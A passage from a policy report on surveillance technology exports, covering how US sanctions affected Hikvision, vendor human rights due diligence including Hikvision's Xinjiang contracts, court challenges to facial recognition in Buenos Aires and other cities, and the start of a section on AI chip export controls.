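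In 2023 HiSilicon began shipping new surveillance chips, this time made in China. Huawei had also announced its own design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, two to three generations behind the most advanced chips. This lag matters less for cameras than for phones. An industry source told Reuters that surveillance chips were "relatively easy to manufacture" compared with smartphone processors.

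The servers that analyse the video are harder to replace. IPVM expected the 2019 listing to hurt Hikvision's AI work in particular, because that work used processors from the American company Nvidia, while cameras could generally do without core American parts. When the US government later restricted Nvidia's best chips, Hikvision told investors that it was unaffected, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI surveillance gear maker Hikvision plays down impact*. Hikvision had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes hundreds of products built on large AI models, including equipment that searches stored video from a written description. The restrictions didn't stop Hikvision from selling this kind of search, though the products might have been better or cheaper if it could have bought any chip.

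American companies had also supplied China's police with a great deal of technology before 2019. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American firms, including IBM, had helped design and build China's surveillance system over several decades. The investigation drew on leaked emails, corporate documents and procurement records. One of its main examples was Landasoft, a former IBM partner that later developed policing software used in Xinjiang. The American companies said they had complied with the law. Listing a company can stop future shipments to it, but Chinese companies keep the designs, software and skills they already have.

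Some partnerships continued after the 2019 listings. Intel, for example, had a partnership for video recorders with Tiandy, which reported branches in about 60 countries. After IPVM's *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant* raised human rights concerns about the partnership, Intel told IPVM that it "will look into" the arrangement. The US had not listed Tiandy at that point.

### What the restrictions cost

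Hikvision's accounts give a rough idea of the financial damage. The table combines its 2018 and 2019 results with figures from its annual reports. Revenue is in billions of yuan, and the other columns show shares of total revenue.

| Year | Total revenue | Overseas revenue | Overseas share | Net profit | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.84 | 14.19 | 28.5% | 22.8% | 9.0% |
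| 2019 | 57.66 | 16.24 | 28.2% | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| 2024 | 92.50 | 31.89 | 34.5% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| 2025 | 92.51 | 34.29 | 37.1% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Between 2018 and 2025, Hikvision's profit fell by 7.5 percentage points as a share of revenue, while its research spending rose by 3.7 points. Before tax, the extra research spending could account for about half of the fall. At 2025 revenue, that extra spending comes to 3.4 billion yuan a year, or about $480 million. Hikvision still made a profit of about $2 billion in 2025.

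Sanctions probably caused only part of this increase. Hikvision's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) shows that research spending had already risen from 7.6 percent of revenue in 2017 to 9.0 percent in 2018, and a company developing large AI models would have needed to spend more anyway. However, Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) presents the steady growth in research since 2018 as a response to a "continuously deteriorating global operating environment". It also says the company faces "severe repression in some foreign countries".

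Higher costs for a vendor don't necessarily lead to higher prices for police. HiSilicon's chips had been the cheapest on the market, according to Security Today, so camera makers that replaced them probably paid more, at least for a while. But Hikvision's overseas sales had a gross margin of 46 percent in 2025, which leaves room to absorb an increase. Even if a vendor does raise its prices, a cheap loan can easily outweigh the increase. If more expensive chips added 5 percent to the price of a safe city system, a loan on Islamabad's terms would more than make up for it, since those terms were worth more than a quarter of the sum lent.

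### Customers lost and gained

In October 2019 Hikvision warned that it might lose overseas customers because of the listing, and its US business was already shrinking. Security Today named Hanwha as the biggest beneficiary of the American bans, especially on projects whose installers wanted fairly cheap cameras without the risk of using a banned brand. The stigma therefore influenced some buyers, including private ones that the purchasing ban didn't directly cover.

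Hikvision's overseas revenue still more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. It grew by an average of 13 percent a year, compared with 16 percent in 2018 and 14 percent in 2019.

These figures cover much more than police cameras. They include robots, smart home devices and car electronics, which contributed about half of the overseas growth in 2025. Hikvision (2026) reports 27.22 billion yuan in overseas revenue from its main business, which is mostly security products. That alone is 68 percent more than all its overseas revenue in 2019, so newer product lines can't explain the whole increase.

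Hikvision told investors that its sales grew significantly faster in emerging markets than in developed ones in the first quarter of 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Hikvision* (2026). Sales rose strongly in the Americas, the Middle East and Africa, and Asia and the Pacific, but relatively slowly in Europe. This fits the idea that vendors are turning to countries without purchasing bans. But Hikvision blamed Europe's slow growth partly on oil prices, and countries with few cameras may buy more of them regardless of US policy. The regional totals also combine sales to shops and offices with sales to police, so they can't show whether repressive governments are buying more.

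To measure the effect of the sanctions, a researcher would need to know how much Hikvision would have sold without them. Its sales within China are an imperfect comparison. Foreign purchasing bans don't apply there, but the restrictions on parts affected products for both markets, and China's property market and public spending had problems of their own, which Hikvision lists among its risks. Domestic sales grew by 16 to 20 percent a year in 2018 and 2019, but by an average of only 6 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. Overseas sales slowed much less, but given these other influences, that doesn't establish that the bans did little harm.

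Uniview, a Chinese competitor that the US didn't list until December 2024, would be a better comparison. A researcher could compare how Hikvision's and Uniview's sales changed in the same countries after 2019. However, customers who left Hikvision may have gone to Uniview, which would exaggerate the effect of the listing, while a chip shortage that hurt both companies would hide part of it. Dahua would need its own analysis, since a smaller company may find it harder to absorb the costs.

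### Leverage and self-sufficiency

Supporters of sanctions can point to lost American customers, higher research spending and several years of trouble with chips. Critics argue that the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to replace American technology sooner.

The critics are right about part of the supply chain. HiSilicon already had 60 percent of the market in 2018, so Chinese companies didn't need sanctions to learn how to design camera chips. Hikvision had also been switching to Chinese components for years, according to TechCentral. The main changes after 2019 were where HiSilicon's chips were manufactured and whose software its engineers used to design them. Chinese companies had wanted independence in these areas too, but losing access to foreign factories and American software made it urgent.

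The US can achieve less with later sanctions once vendors can replace foreign parts. American restrictions nearly shut down ZTE, which depended on American parts, in 2018 before Washington backed down. Hikvision, restricted a year later, could keep producing. If HiSilicon can now supply camera makers with large numbers of Chinese-manufactured chips, threatening to withhold foreign ones will have even less effect.

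The restrictions seem to have made little difference so far to the police forces that buy safe city systems. They may have had to wait longer for some AI equipment around 2021, but Hikvision's sales and product range have grown since then. The US probably has more remaining leverage over the AI chips in servers than over the cameras, because powerful processors are much harder to replace.

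## Whether vendors' own checks work

A vendor can refuse to sell to a police force even when export law and sanctions allow the sale. Due diligence means a company's own checks on who its customers are and what harm its product may do. The main international standard for it is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to abuse through its own activities. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) explains that it should also try to prevent abuse directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute. A vendor whose technicians help police hunt for a government critic is contributing to abuse. If the police misuse the cameras without the vendor's help, the vendor is still linked to the abuse and should use whatever influence it has to stop it.

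### From principles to a camera sale

In September 2020 the US State Department (2020) published voluntary guidance for American companies on applying the principles to surveillance sales to foreign governments. The guidance is most useful for sales that don't need an export licence. The table applies it to the sale discussed under export licences, in which a police force that once used cameras to arrest peaceful protesters wants 1,000 more, with facial recognition. The illustrations in the last column are not the department's own.

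| Step | The State Department's advice | The 1,000-camera sale |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the buyer | Check the record of the particular agency, and find out who else may use the product | Treat the protest arrests as a red flag, and ask whether an intelligence agency will get the video |
| Assess the risk | Consider what the product can reveal about people, and whether laws and courts limit its use | Find out whether police need a warrant to search for a face |
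| Limit the sale | Remove risky functions and write permitted uses into the contract | Leave out face searches of stored video, or forbid their use on peaceful protests |
| Monitor | Follow the news, accept anonymous complaints, and review the customer before renewals and after political changes | Inspect the search logs, and review the contract after a coup |
| Suspend | Stop updates and support, or disable the product remotely while investigating a credible complaint | Switch off facial recognition but leave the emergency cameras running |
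| Provide remedy | Investigate, reply securely to the person who complained, and provide remedy where possible | Help a wrongly arrested protester get the records that could clear her |

The department also advises companies to report publicly on their checks and on credible complaints at least once a year.

This is a sensible list, but a vendor could follow most of it and still make the sale. The department says a red flag alone doesn't mean a company should cancel a sale, and leaves the company to weigh it against other factors. Remedy is probably the hardest step, because people rarely learn that a camera led the police to them, let alone which company made it.

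Vendors can suspend a system remotely only if they keep some control over it, for which the department recommends cloud access and expiring licence keys. Many governments would refuse to give a foreign company that much power over their police, especially if they fear it might spy on them.

ITIF (2019), an American technology policy institute, objected to a draft of the guidance, arguing that many companies can't judge whether a foreign agency is likely to violate human rights. This is a fair point about small software firms, but it is much less convincing for a vendor like Huawei, which hosted Ugandan police officers at its headquarters before selling them a system.

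### When a company can be expected to refuse

Due diligence can prevent abuse only if the vendor knows how the buyer will use the system and can affect that use. The vendor also needs a reason to act on what it knows, which for most companies means losing more by selling than by refusing. In money terms, refusing pays when:

**chance of exposure × cost of exposure > profit on the sale + later business lost by refusing**

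Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor would make $10 million from a sale and would lose another $10 million in later business by refusing it. If there is a 10 percent chance that abuse comes to light and costs the company $50 million in fines and lost customers, the expected cost is $5 million, so selling is more profitable. Refusing would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure rose above 40 percent, or the cost of exposure above $200 million.

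Some managers will refuse a sale on principle, regardless of the figures. But a company that relies on them for its checks may stop refusing such sales when they leave.

### Hikvision's review of its Xinjiang contracts

Hikvision's work in Xinjiang is the best documented test of a vendor's own checks. The sales were domestic, so the company had less excuse than an exporter would for not knowing how its products were used.

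The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020) describes five contracts that Hikvision signed with authorities in the region in 2017, worth a total of 1.86 billion yuan. The project in Moyu county included about 35,000 cameras and facial recognition at 967 mosques. The Moyu and Pishan projects also included surveillance systems for detention camps. Hikvision agreed to operate and maintain the systems as well as build them.

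In January 2019, nine months before the US put it on the Entity List, Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review the contracts. The company never published his full report. In 2021 it released one sentence, in which his team said it did not find that Hikvision had "knowingly or intentionally committed human rights abuses itself" or acted in wilful disregard.

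In 2023, someone leaked a recording of a talk Prosper had given to Hikvision's business partners in Australia. According to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), he said his team had received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them line by line. The Moyu contract worried him most because it identified Uyghurs as a group and called for surveillance of religious sites. He said the team had told Hikvision, "We're not going to absolve the company."

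In the recording, Prosper also said the team didn't think Hikvision was responsible, and that the company had built the systems without knowing how the government meant to use them. But he said there were "some flags you should have looked at". The published sentence left out this finding that due diligence had failed. Hikvision had been a little more open with the Norwegian council, telling it that the review had found weaknesses in the company's compliance system.

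Prosper attributed the missed warnings to a "blind spot", saying that Chinese companies heard about terrorism but not about foreign complaints of abuse. This might explain why Hikvision signed the contracts in 2017, but it can't explain why the company kept them. As The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023) points out, Hikvision said in its report announcing the review that it read every report about abuses seriously.

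Hikvision (2021) told Britain's surveillance camera commissioner in a letter that it had implemented the UN Guiding Principles, set up a technical ethics committee and appointed compliance staff across its business. The measures it listed don't include a promise to refuse any type of buyer. In January 2024 the company joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate responsibility scheme.

The commissioner had also asked whether Hikvision accepted that crimes were being committed against Uyghurs. The company replied that it was "not a competent arbiter" of that question. A vendor that won't judge whether its customer is committing abuses can't complete the first step of the State Department's checklist.

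Promises about products are easier to check. In 2020 Hikvision said that its products could no longer identify ethnic minorities, but The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports that the company was still selling cameras with that function three years later.

Hikvision ended the five contracts in December 2024, Reuters (2024) reported. That was almost six years after it had commissioned the review, and 21 months after the US had put the five subsidiaries that held the contracts on the Entity List. The timing suggests that American pressure mattered more than the review. Hikvision may also have left because local governments were failing to pay. Dahua left five Xinjiang projects of its own the same month without explaining why, but its filing mentioned "debt resolution", according to Reuters' *China's Dahua Technology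 to exit projects in Xinjiang*.

The contracts' total value over a decade or more was less than 4 percent of Hikvision's revenue in 2018 alone. Refusing them could still have been expensive, because the company made more than 70 percent of its sales inside China that year and a Chinese state company owned about 42 percent of its shares.

### What investors can do

Norway's Council on Ethics recommended in January 2020 that the country's state pension fund exclude Hikvision. It found an unacceptable risk that the company was contributing to serious human rights abuses, partly because Hikvision had committed to running the systems for so long, with terms of 11 to 21 years in four of the contracts.

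Hikvision replied that it hadn't intended any wrongdoing, that the US sanctions were political, and that it hadn't known what happened inside the camps. The council answered that a company can contribute to abuse without intending to, and noted that Hikvision hadn't explained what it was doing to avoid contributing in future. The council's test is better than the one in Hikvision's published sentence, which concerns the company's state of mind rather than the effects of its work.

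The fund never formally excluded Hikvision. By September 2020 it no longer held the shares, so the central bank, which manages the fund, didn't process the Council on Ethics' recommendation to exclude the company, and the council withdrew it. The fund had owned only 0.32 percent of Hikvision at the end of 2018. When an investor sells a stake like that, someone else buys it, and the company loses no revenue. Exclusion could hurt more if many large funds did it and made it harder for the company to raise money. The council's main contribution was probably its published account of the contracts, which included procurement records that were no longer public.

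Under interim guidelines introduced in 2025, the Council on Ethics passes information to the central bank but no longer recommends exclusions, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

### "Governments decide"

Huawei defended itself in the Ecuador case by saying that governments are responsible for how they use its systems. Buyers do make most of the decisions, but the UN principles also make the vendor responsible, and its responsibility is greater when its staff work alongside the police, as Huawei staff did in Uganda.

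Hikvision has a stronger version of this defence outside China. Its statement about Myanmar (Hikvision, 2023) said that its overseas customers are usually distributors and installers, not the final users, and that it had never sold directly to government authorities there. A camera maker may not know where a distributor's stock ends up. The State Department says vendors should require resellers to do their own human rights checks. That could work for a large police project, since an installer ordering thousands of cameras and a command centre can hardly hide who the customer is, but it would do little about a few dozen cameras bought from a warehouse.

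### Three American bans

Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American companies in their data had gone further than checking buyers one by one and published a ban on some surveillance AI sales. IBM restricts sales by type of regime, Microsoft doesn't sell to police departments, and Google doesn't sell to any government.

A general ban is easier to apply than a case-by-case review, because a salesperson only needs to know who the customer is. But a ban on sales to police departments might not cover an intelligence agency like the one that received Ecuador's camera footage.

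The trade data show no sign that the bans moved American sales away from autocracies. Beraja and colleagues found that before the first ban, Microsoft's in 2018, American sales leaned, if anything, more towards mature democracies than they did over the whole period.

This is a weak test of the bans, because the economists were checking whether the bans explained China's export pattern. Dropping the later years removed more than half of the deals, and deals by the other 20 American companies could have hidden any change at IBM, Microsoft and Google. A better test would follow those three companies' sales separately.

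### How the cases compare

The table scores the main cases against the three conditions. The scores are judgements, and those for cost are the least certain because outsiders rarely know what a company expected to lose.

| Case | Could the vendor know the use? | Could it affect the use? | Did selling cost more than refusing? | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision in Xinjiang | Yes, from the contracts | Yes, as builder and operator | Probably not before 2023 | Left after seven years |
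| Hikvision sales through foreign distributors | Often not | Only a little | Probably not | Kept selling |
| Huawei in Uganda | Yes, through its technicians | Partly | Probably not | Denied wrongdoing |
| ZTE in Venezuela | Yes, through its developers | Yes | Probably not | Stayed to develop the market |
| Sandvine in Pakistan | Probably | Partly | Possibly, as scrutiny grew | Left in 2023 |
| IBM, Microsoft and Google | Varied | Yes, by not selling | Possibly, given their reputations | Restricted sales |

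Most of these vendors could have known enough to ask questions, and several had staff who could affect what happened. The vendors differed more in what they stood to lose. Better screening would therefore help mainly with sales through distributors. In Xinjiang or Venezuela, the vendor would have needed a stronger reason to act on what it could already see.

### Would someone else make the sale?

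Vendors often argue that if they refuse, a less careful company will take their place. Pakistan's internet filter is good evidence for this, since Geedge replaced Sandvine within a year and expanded the system.

Most buyers also seem to have alternatives, judging by the data on deals. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 6.4 smart city deals with foreign companies between 2008 and 2021: 0.4 with American companies, 1.4 with Chinese ones and 4.6 with companies from other countries. If every American company had refused these governments, the governments would have lost about 6 percent of their deals, even if no other company had stepped in. Switching would not necessarily cost more, either. In the few deals whose price Beraja and colleagues know, the median contract was $22.5 million for Chinese exporters and $21.5 million for others.

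But a count of suppliers doesn't show that their products are interchangeable. Many of these deals were probably for a single component, and few companies can offer a national system along with a loan to pay for it. Replacing a vendor is also harder once its system is running, as Ecuador found when sanctions cut off CEIEC. So a vendor may cause more disruption by withdrawing support from an installed system than by turning down a tender.

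A careful vendor might also do some good by staying in the market, for example by leaving out face searches or requiring logs. This is the strongest argument for selling to a buyer it has doubts about, but a company can't make that argument if it sells the same product on the same terms as its competitors.

The State Department asks companies to consider, among other factors, whether a product is widely available or offers something unique, so a rare capability calls for more caution. Under the UN principles, a company remains responsible for its own contribution even if a competitor would have made the same one. The argument that a competitor would make the sale anyway is therefore a poor excuse for taking part, although it is a good reason not to expect much from one company's refusal. The argument would be much weaker if all vendors had to follow the same rules.

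### What EU law will require

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, was meant to create such rules for large companies. The EU has since greatly reduced its scope and twice delayed the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 2025 "stop-the-clock" directive extended the original July 2026 deadline by a year, according to Eubelius, a Belgian law firm. The Omnibus I Directive, which took effect in March 2026, then moved the deadline to 26 July 2028, Linklaters (2026) reports. There is therefore no record yet of how well the law works.

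The directive now covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million in the 2024 version. Thales is big enough to be covered, but a specialist like Utimaco, which supplied phone interception technology to Pakistan, is probably too small. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, calls the changes a "massive rollback" but still considers the law a landmark.

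The directive covers foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Hikvision's overseas revenue in 2025 was roughly €4 billion, so it would be covered only if more than a third of that came from the EU. Huawei is much larger and may well be covered.

Even a company that the directive covers has few duties concerning what its customers do. DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* explains that the directive applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", which includes only selected downstream partners. These are businesses that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. That definition leaves out a police force that uses a safe city system to search for protesters, so the directive largely misses the main risk of such a system.

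It may cover some of the work vendors do after a sale. If a company's engineers help the police run searches, that help is part of the company's operations, so it would probably have to assess the risk of abuse.

The penalties are modest compared with the value of a large contract. Omnibus I capped fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover and removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, according to Particle News. Victims who sue will have to rely on each country's law. For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine would be €45 million. That is close to the cost of exposure in the invented example above, where selling was still profitable unless the company had a high chance of being caught.

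## What courts, laws and campaigners in the buying countries have stopped

Courts and regulators in a buying country can order the police to stop using a system they already own, which officials in Washington or Brussels can't do. The table lists the main safeguards a country can apply, roughly in the order they could affect a purchase.

| Safeguard | What it can do | What often weakens it |
|---|---|---|
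| Open procurement | Reveal the vendor, price and functions before anyone signs | Tied loans and secrecy clauses |
| Impact assessment | Make the police describe the system and its risks in advance | The police may write it themselves, after the purchase |
| A specific law on cameras and facial recognition | Limit whom police may search for and how long they keep footage | Broad exceptions for security |
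| Data protection authority | Inspect the system and order changes | Little power over the police |
| Court review | Suspend the system and force the police to hand over records | Someone must have the right to sue |
| Free press | Find misuse that victims don't know about | Officials can ignore its questions |

Wakabi told CIVICUS that none of the 11 African countries in the IDS survey has a legal framework that can balance security against people's rights. According to Biometric Update, almost all of them lack a specific law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. The IDS researchers recommend laws that define permitted uses, limit how long vendors can keep data, and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring.

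The researchers used their own judgement to decide whether a framework was adequate, and some of these countries do have general privacy laws. But Roberts's earlier review of six countries, *Surveillance Law in Africa*, found that existing surveillance law was failing to protect privacy there too.

### How an exemption can empty a privacy law

Mauritius has one of Africa's most respected data protection laws. A UN privacy expert called the country a leading example in the region, according to the Africa Digital Rights Hub. Its data protection commissioner says Mauritius is seeking an EU adequacy decision in 2026, which would recognise its protections as equivalent to Europe's (Biometric Update's *There’s no digital ID without data protection*).

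The Parliament of Mauritius (2017) passed the Data Protection Act in the same year the government signed its Huawei contracts. Section 44 of the Act allows exemptions for purposes including national security, defence and the prevention of crime. Preventing crime is the stated purpose of the whole safe city system, so the police can try to invoke the exemption for almost anything they do with the cameras. Exemptions are supposed to be necessary and proportionate, but the prime minister can also exempt data from any part of the Act on security grounds, and a certificate signed by the prime minister counts as conclusive proof in court.

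Suppose a journalist in Port Louis thinks the police have searched for her face. A data protection law would normally let her ask what they hold about her. If they can refuse on security grounds, she can't get the evidence she needs to sue them.

Mauritian courts have restrained the state before. After rulings in 2015, the government erased a database of fingerprints it had collected from more than 900,000 people for a new identity card. The Mauritian newspaper L'Express reports that the cards had cost 1.1 billion rupees and the deletion cost another 23 million. The government kept the cards and still collected fingerprints to produce them.

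The rulings came after the state had spent the money, but they still led to the destruction of the database. They didn't stop the party that had opposed the biometric card while out of power from going ahead with Huawei's facial recognition cameras in 2017. A ruling about stored fingerprints doesn't automatically cover faces, so campaigners would have had to start again.

### Buenos Aires: the records behind the cameras

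The best documented case of a court stopping facial recognition is in Buenos Aires. In 2019 the city launched a system that used about 300 cameras to find fugitives. The local company Danaide installed it, and the recognition software reportedly came from the Russian firm NtechLab, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023) reports that Danaide won the contract six minutes after the city published the tender.

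The system took ID numbers from a national list of fugitives, fetched the matching photographs from the national ID registry and searched for those faces. Mistakes in the list therefore led to arrests. Guillermo Ibarrola spent six days in custody because someone had entered his ID number for another man with the same name. The software had recognised his face correctly, so a more accurate algorithm wouldn't have helped him.

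Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports that 141 of the 1,648 people detained, about 9 percent, had no warrant against them. Marcelo D'Alessandro, the city's security minister at the time, said the system had caught almost 1,700 fugitives, including rapists and murderers.

The law allowed the city to search only for people on the fugitive list. In December 2020 the Argentine Observatory of Computer Law (ODIA), a campaign group, sued the city, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. Judge Roberto Andrés Gallardo ordered a forensic search of the security ministry's computers and suspended the system in April 2022.

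The investigation found that the city had asked the ID registry for biometric data 9,392,372 times, although there were only about 40,000 fugitives. It had requested the data of Vice President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner 226 times and that of President Alberto Fernández 76 times. It had also requested the data of journalists and human rights activists.

The total is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that downloaded the same 40,000 photographs every day would make 9.4 million requests in about eight months. But repeated downloads can't explain requests about people who weren't fugitives, and CIVICUS Monitor reproduces a claim, credited to CELS, that the requests concerned 7 million different people.

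D'Alessandro said officials had made such requests to check people's identities, for example at football stadiums, and that courts had asked the city to verify the vice president's identity in her criminal cases. The journalists who investigated the case accepted that the requests alone couldn't show what the city had done with the data.

The forensic report is stronger evidence because it covers the search system itself. It found 15,459 people in the system who weren't on the fugitive list. Someone had manually deleted 356 records and the logs that would have shown whose they were. The system had 17 administrator accounts, and at least six user accounts weren't linked to a real person, which contradicted the minister's assurance that every search was traceable.

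Some of the 15,459 may have been former fugitives. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) notes that a cleanup in 2020 reduced the national list from 46,000 records to 33,000. If the city kept the 13,000 deleted names in its own system, and the experts compared that system with the shorter list, old records could explain most of the discrepancy. Keeping them would still have broken the city's own rules, which required it to destroy the data once a warrant ended.

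The published findings show that the city obtained data on politicians and journalists, and that it could search for thousands of people it had no right to look for. They don't show that the politicians and journalists were among those thousands, or that police used the cameras to follow any of them.

Argentina's data protection law hadn't prevented this. The agreement that gave the city access to the registry relied on an exception in that law, according to a document from the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), the public prosecution service. The agreement did require the city to destroy data it no longer needed, with a registry official present, and to make a written record of the destruction. Sergio Rodríguez, a prosecutor who investigated the case, said he hadn't found any of these records.

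### What the ruling required, and whether it lasted

The city accused Gallardo of bias. In July 2022 its highest court removed him from the case and upheld the city's challenge to his order suspending the system, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports. But that September another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, and an appeal court upheld her decision in April 2023.

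Liberatori's ruling left the law that authorised the system in place. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*, the city could restart the system only after setting up the oversight committee that its own law already required, registering its surveillance systems, assessing the impact on data protection and consulting the public. The public defender also had to be able to carry out its oversight role. The appeal decision didn't examine how the city had bought the software, an omission that Costa's *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* calls a blind spot.

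The city also had to get the software audited, which proved very difficult. Auditors can test a system as a "black box", by feeding in data and looking for bias in the results. They can also check how it handles personal data, or take it apart and test each module. Danaide said it couldn't provide the information for the audit because it held only a commercial licence for another company's product. A buyer can avoid this problem fairly easily by requiring access for auditors before it signs the contract, but after the sale it depends on the vendor's cooperation.

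The system was still off when Amnesty International completed its 2026 report. That October, AgendAR's *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (2026) reported that the suspension had been lifted on condition that the system could be audited, and that the type of audit was still under discussion. The city plans to have judges request each addition to the watchlist and to use a new vendor, which won't be allowed to train its own AI on the city's footage.

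AgendAR says the city has reportedly already hired Clearview AI. Amnesty documents that the national security ministry bought a Clearview licence, so the claim may mix up the city and national governments, or both may be customers.

If the system returns in this form, the lawsuit will have produced more than a four-year pause. Requiring a judge to approve each name would address the main abuse in the case, and an audit could detect accounts that nobody can trace. But the oversight committee had not met once by September 2023, according to Victoria Montenegro, one of its members, so it is too early to assume the new controls will work.

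### Why the case succeeded

The law in Buenos Aires made the case easier to bring. The court treated privacy as a collective right, so ODIA could sue on behalf of the city's residents without proving that the cameras had harmed any of its members. ODIA also used an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. In a country where only an identified victim can sue, the case might never have started, because few people know that police have searched for them.

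The judge could also compare records from different institutions, because the city ran the cameras while the national government ran the ID registry and the fugitive list. Political rivalry also helped. The city police and the airport police signed the forensic report together, although they answered to bitterly opposed governments. If one party had controlled both governments, the experts might have had less access or less credibility.

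Gallardo's order was easier to give because the system was already off. The city had stopped using it in 2020, when pandemic masks made it less effective, so the order didn't take away a tool the police were using every day.

Public anger had little to do with it. When reporters interviewed people in the central Plaza de Mayo in 2023, hardly anyone minded the cameras and nobody had heard of the data scandal.

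The ruling also had a narrow reach. While the system was off, the city bought drones and more cameras, including mobile ones. Argentina's national government adopted a protocol for comparing faces after an event, the kind of search best suited to identifying protesters. Brodersen (2025) reports in *Reconocimiento facial* that elsewhere, systems remained active in the province of Salta and the municipality of Tigre, and new projects were advancing in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. A national count of active facial recognition projects rose from four in 2021 to six.

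### São Paulo, Belgrade, Rabat and Hyderabad

Legal challenges in São Paulo have had mixed results. In 2018 a consumer group sued ViaQuatro, a private metro operator, over advertising screens whose cameras estimated passengers' age, sex and emotions. The courts ordered the company to stop and later to pay damages. Public defenders and rights groups also sued the state-owned metro, and in March 2022 a judge provisionally barred it from using facial recognition on passengers.

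The city government's much larger project, Smart Sampa, went ahead. In May 2023 a judge suspended the tender for its 20,000 cameras, partly because of the risk of discrimination against Black people, but within days a higher court accepted the city's security arguments and lifted the suspension. The city signed the contract that August and has since started using the system. The campaigners failed even though they acted before installation, which is usually the best time because the city hasn't yet spent the money.

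Campaigners in Belgrade had more success against draft laws on biometric surveillance than against the cameras themselves. After the government announced in 2019 that Huawei would supply a thousand cameras, the police refused to release key documents, but the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, found details of the project on Huawei's own website. Serbia's data protection commissioner then judged the police's impact assessment inadequate. Volunteers mapped the cameras in a campaign called Thousands of Cameras. In September 2021 the government withdrew a draft police law that would have authorised biometric surveillance, and in December 2022 it withdrew another.

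The cameras stayed up, so a later government would need only a new law and perhaps a software update to start using facial recognition. But refusing legal permission gives a defendant grounds to challenge evidence from facial recognition, and makes it harder for the police to use the system openly.

Campaigners in Buenos Aires also used mapping to partly make up for official secrecy. The city refused to reveal where its cameras were, so in October 2025 Amnesty and other groups used Google Street View to find those within eight blocks of the national Congress, a common place for protests. Such a map shows where people might be filmed, but not whether anyone searches the footage.

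A data protection authority can give a government time to write a law by temporarily banning facial recognition, but the ban changes little if no law follows. Morocco's authority announced a moratorium on facial recognition and called for wider consultation, according to the Institute of Development Studies. The moratorium lapsed, and in August 2022 Morocco began seeking suppliers of facial recognition for Rabat's airport.

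In Hyderabad, India, the activist S. Q. Masood challenged police use of facial recognition after officers stopped and photographed him in the street in 2021. The state's high court agreed to hear the case and asked the government to respond in January 2022, but the police could keep using the technology in the meantime. Masood had the right to sue and a personal experience to describe, but he didn't start with anything like the records Gallardo obtained.

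### Where local safeguards fail

In *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights*, Oloyede recommends suing to challenge surveillance that violates constitutional rights, and says such lawsuits need independent courts, independent media and a strong civil society. Governments that use cameras against their opponents tend to weaken all three. A lawsuit like ODIA's is hard to imagine in Myanmar, where the army suspended parts of the privacy law after its coup. Local safeguards are therefore weakest where misuse is most likely, which fits the tentative evidence that Huawei's projects increased repression more in Africa's autocracies than in its democracies.

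Some countries have safeguards that only partly work. Pakistan's Supreme Court was independent enough to annul the Islamabad contract, but the government revived the contract because it needed the Chinese loan. In Argentina, Amnesty found that the national government had expanded its surveillance powers mostly by decree since December 2023. The security ministry only partly answered Amnesty's questions about facial recognition and refused to answer any about its monitoring of social media. Anyone bringing a similar lawsuit against the national government would have a harder time getting the records.

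Outside money could help where courts are reasonably independent but campaigners can't afford lawyers or forensic experts. Wakabi wants donors and exporting countries to fund independent monitoring in Africa. Lenders could also require secure search logs and an impact assessment before they release money, but a government that wants to watch its opponents would probably choose a lender without those conditions.

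## Controlling AI chips and computing power

A police force that can't get cameras from one company can usually buy them from another, but companies that want to train the most advanced AI models have fewer options. They need thousands of AI chips, processors built to do enormous numbers of calculations at once, and very few firms can supply these chips. The United States has restricted exports of them to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies use remotely, in data centres abroad.

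### Why chips are easier to control than cameras

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the advanced AI chips that other firms can buy. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. A government with influence over any of these firms can delay production.

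The price of AI chips also makes them easier to control. If an H200 costs about $30,000, 10,000 of them cost about $300 million, more than twice the value of Uganda's Huawei contract. A seller can afford to investigate a customer that spends so much. The chips also have to be physically delivered, and the customer needs a large building and a lot of electricity to run them.

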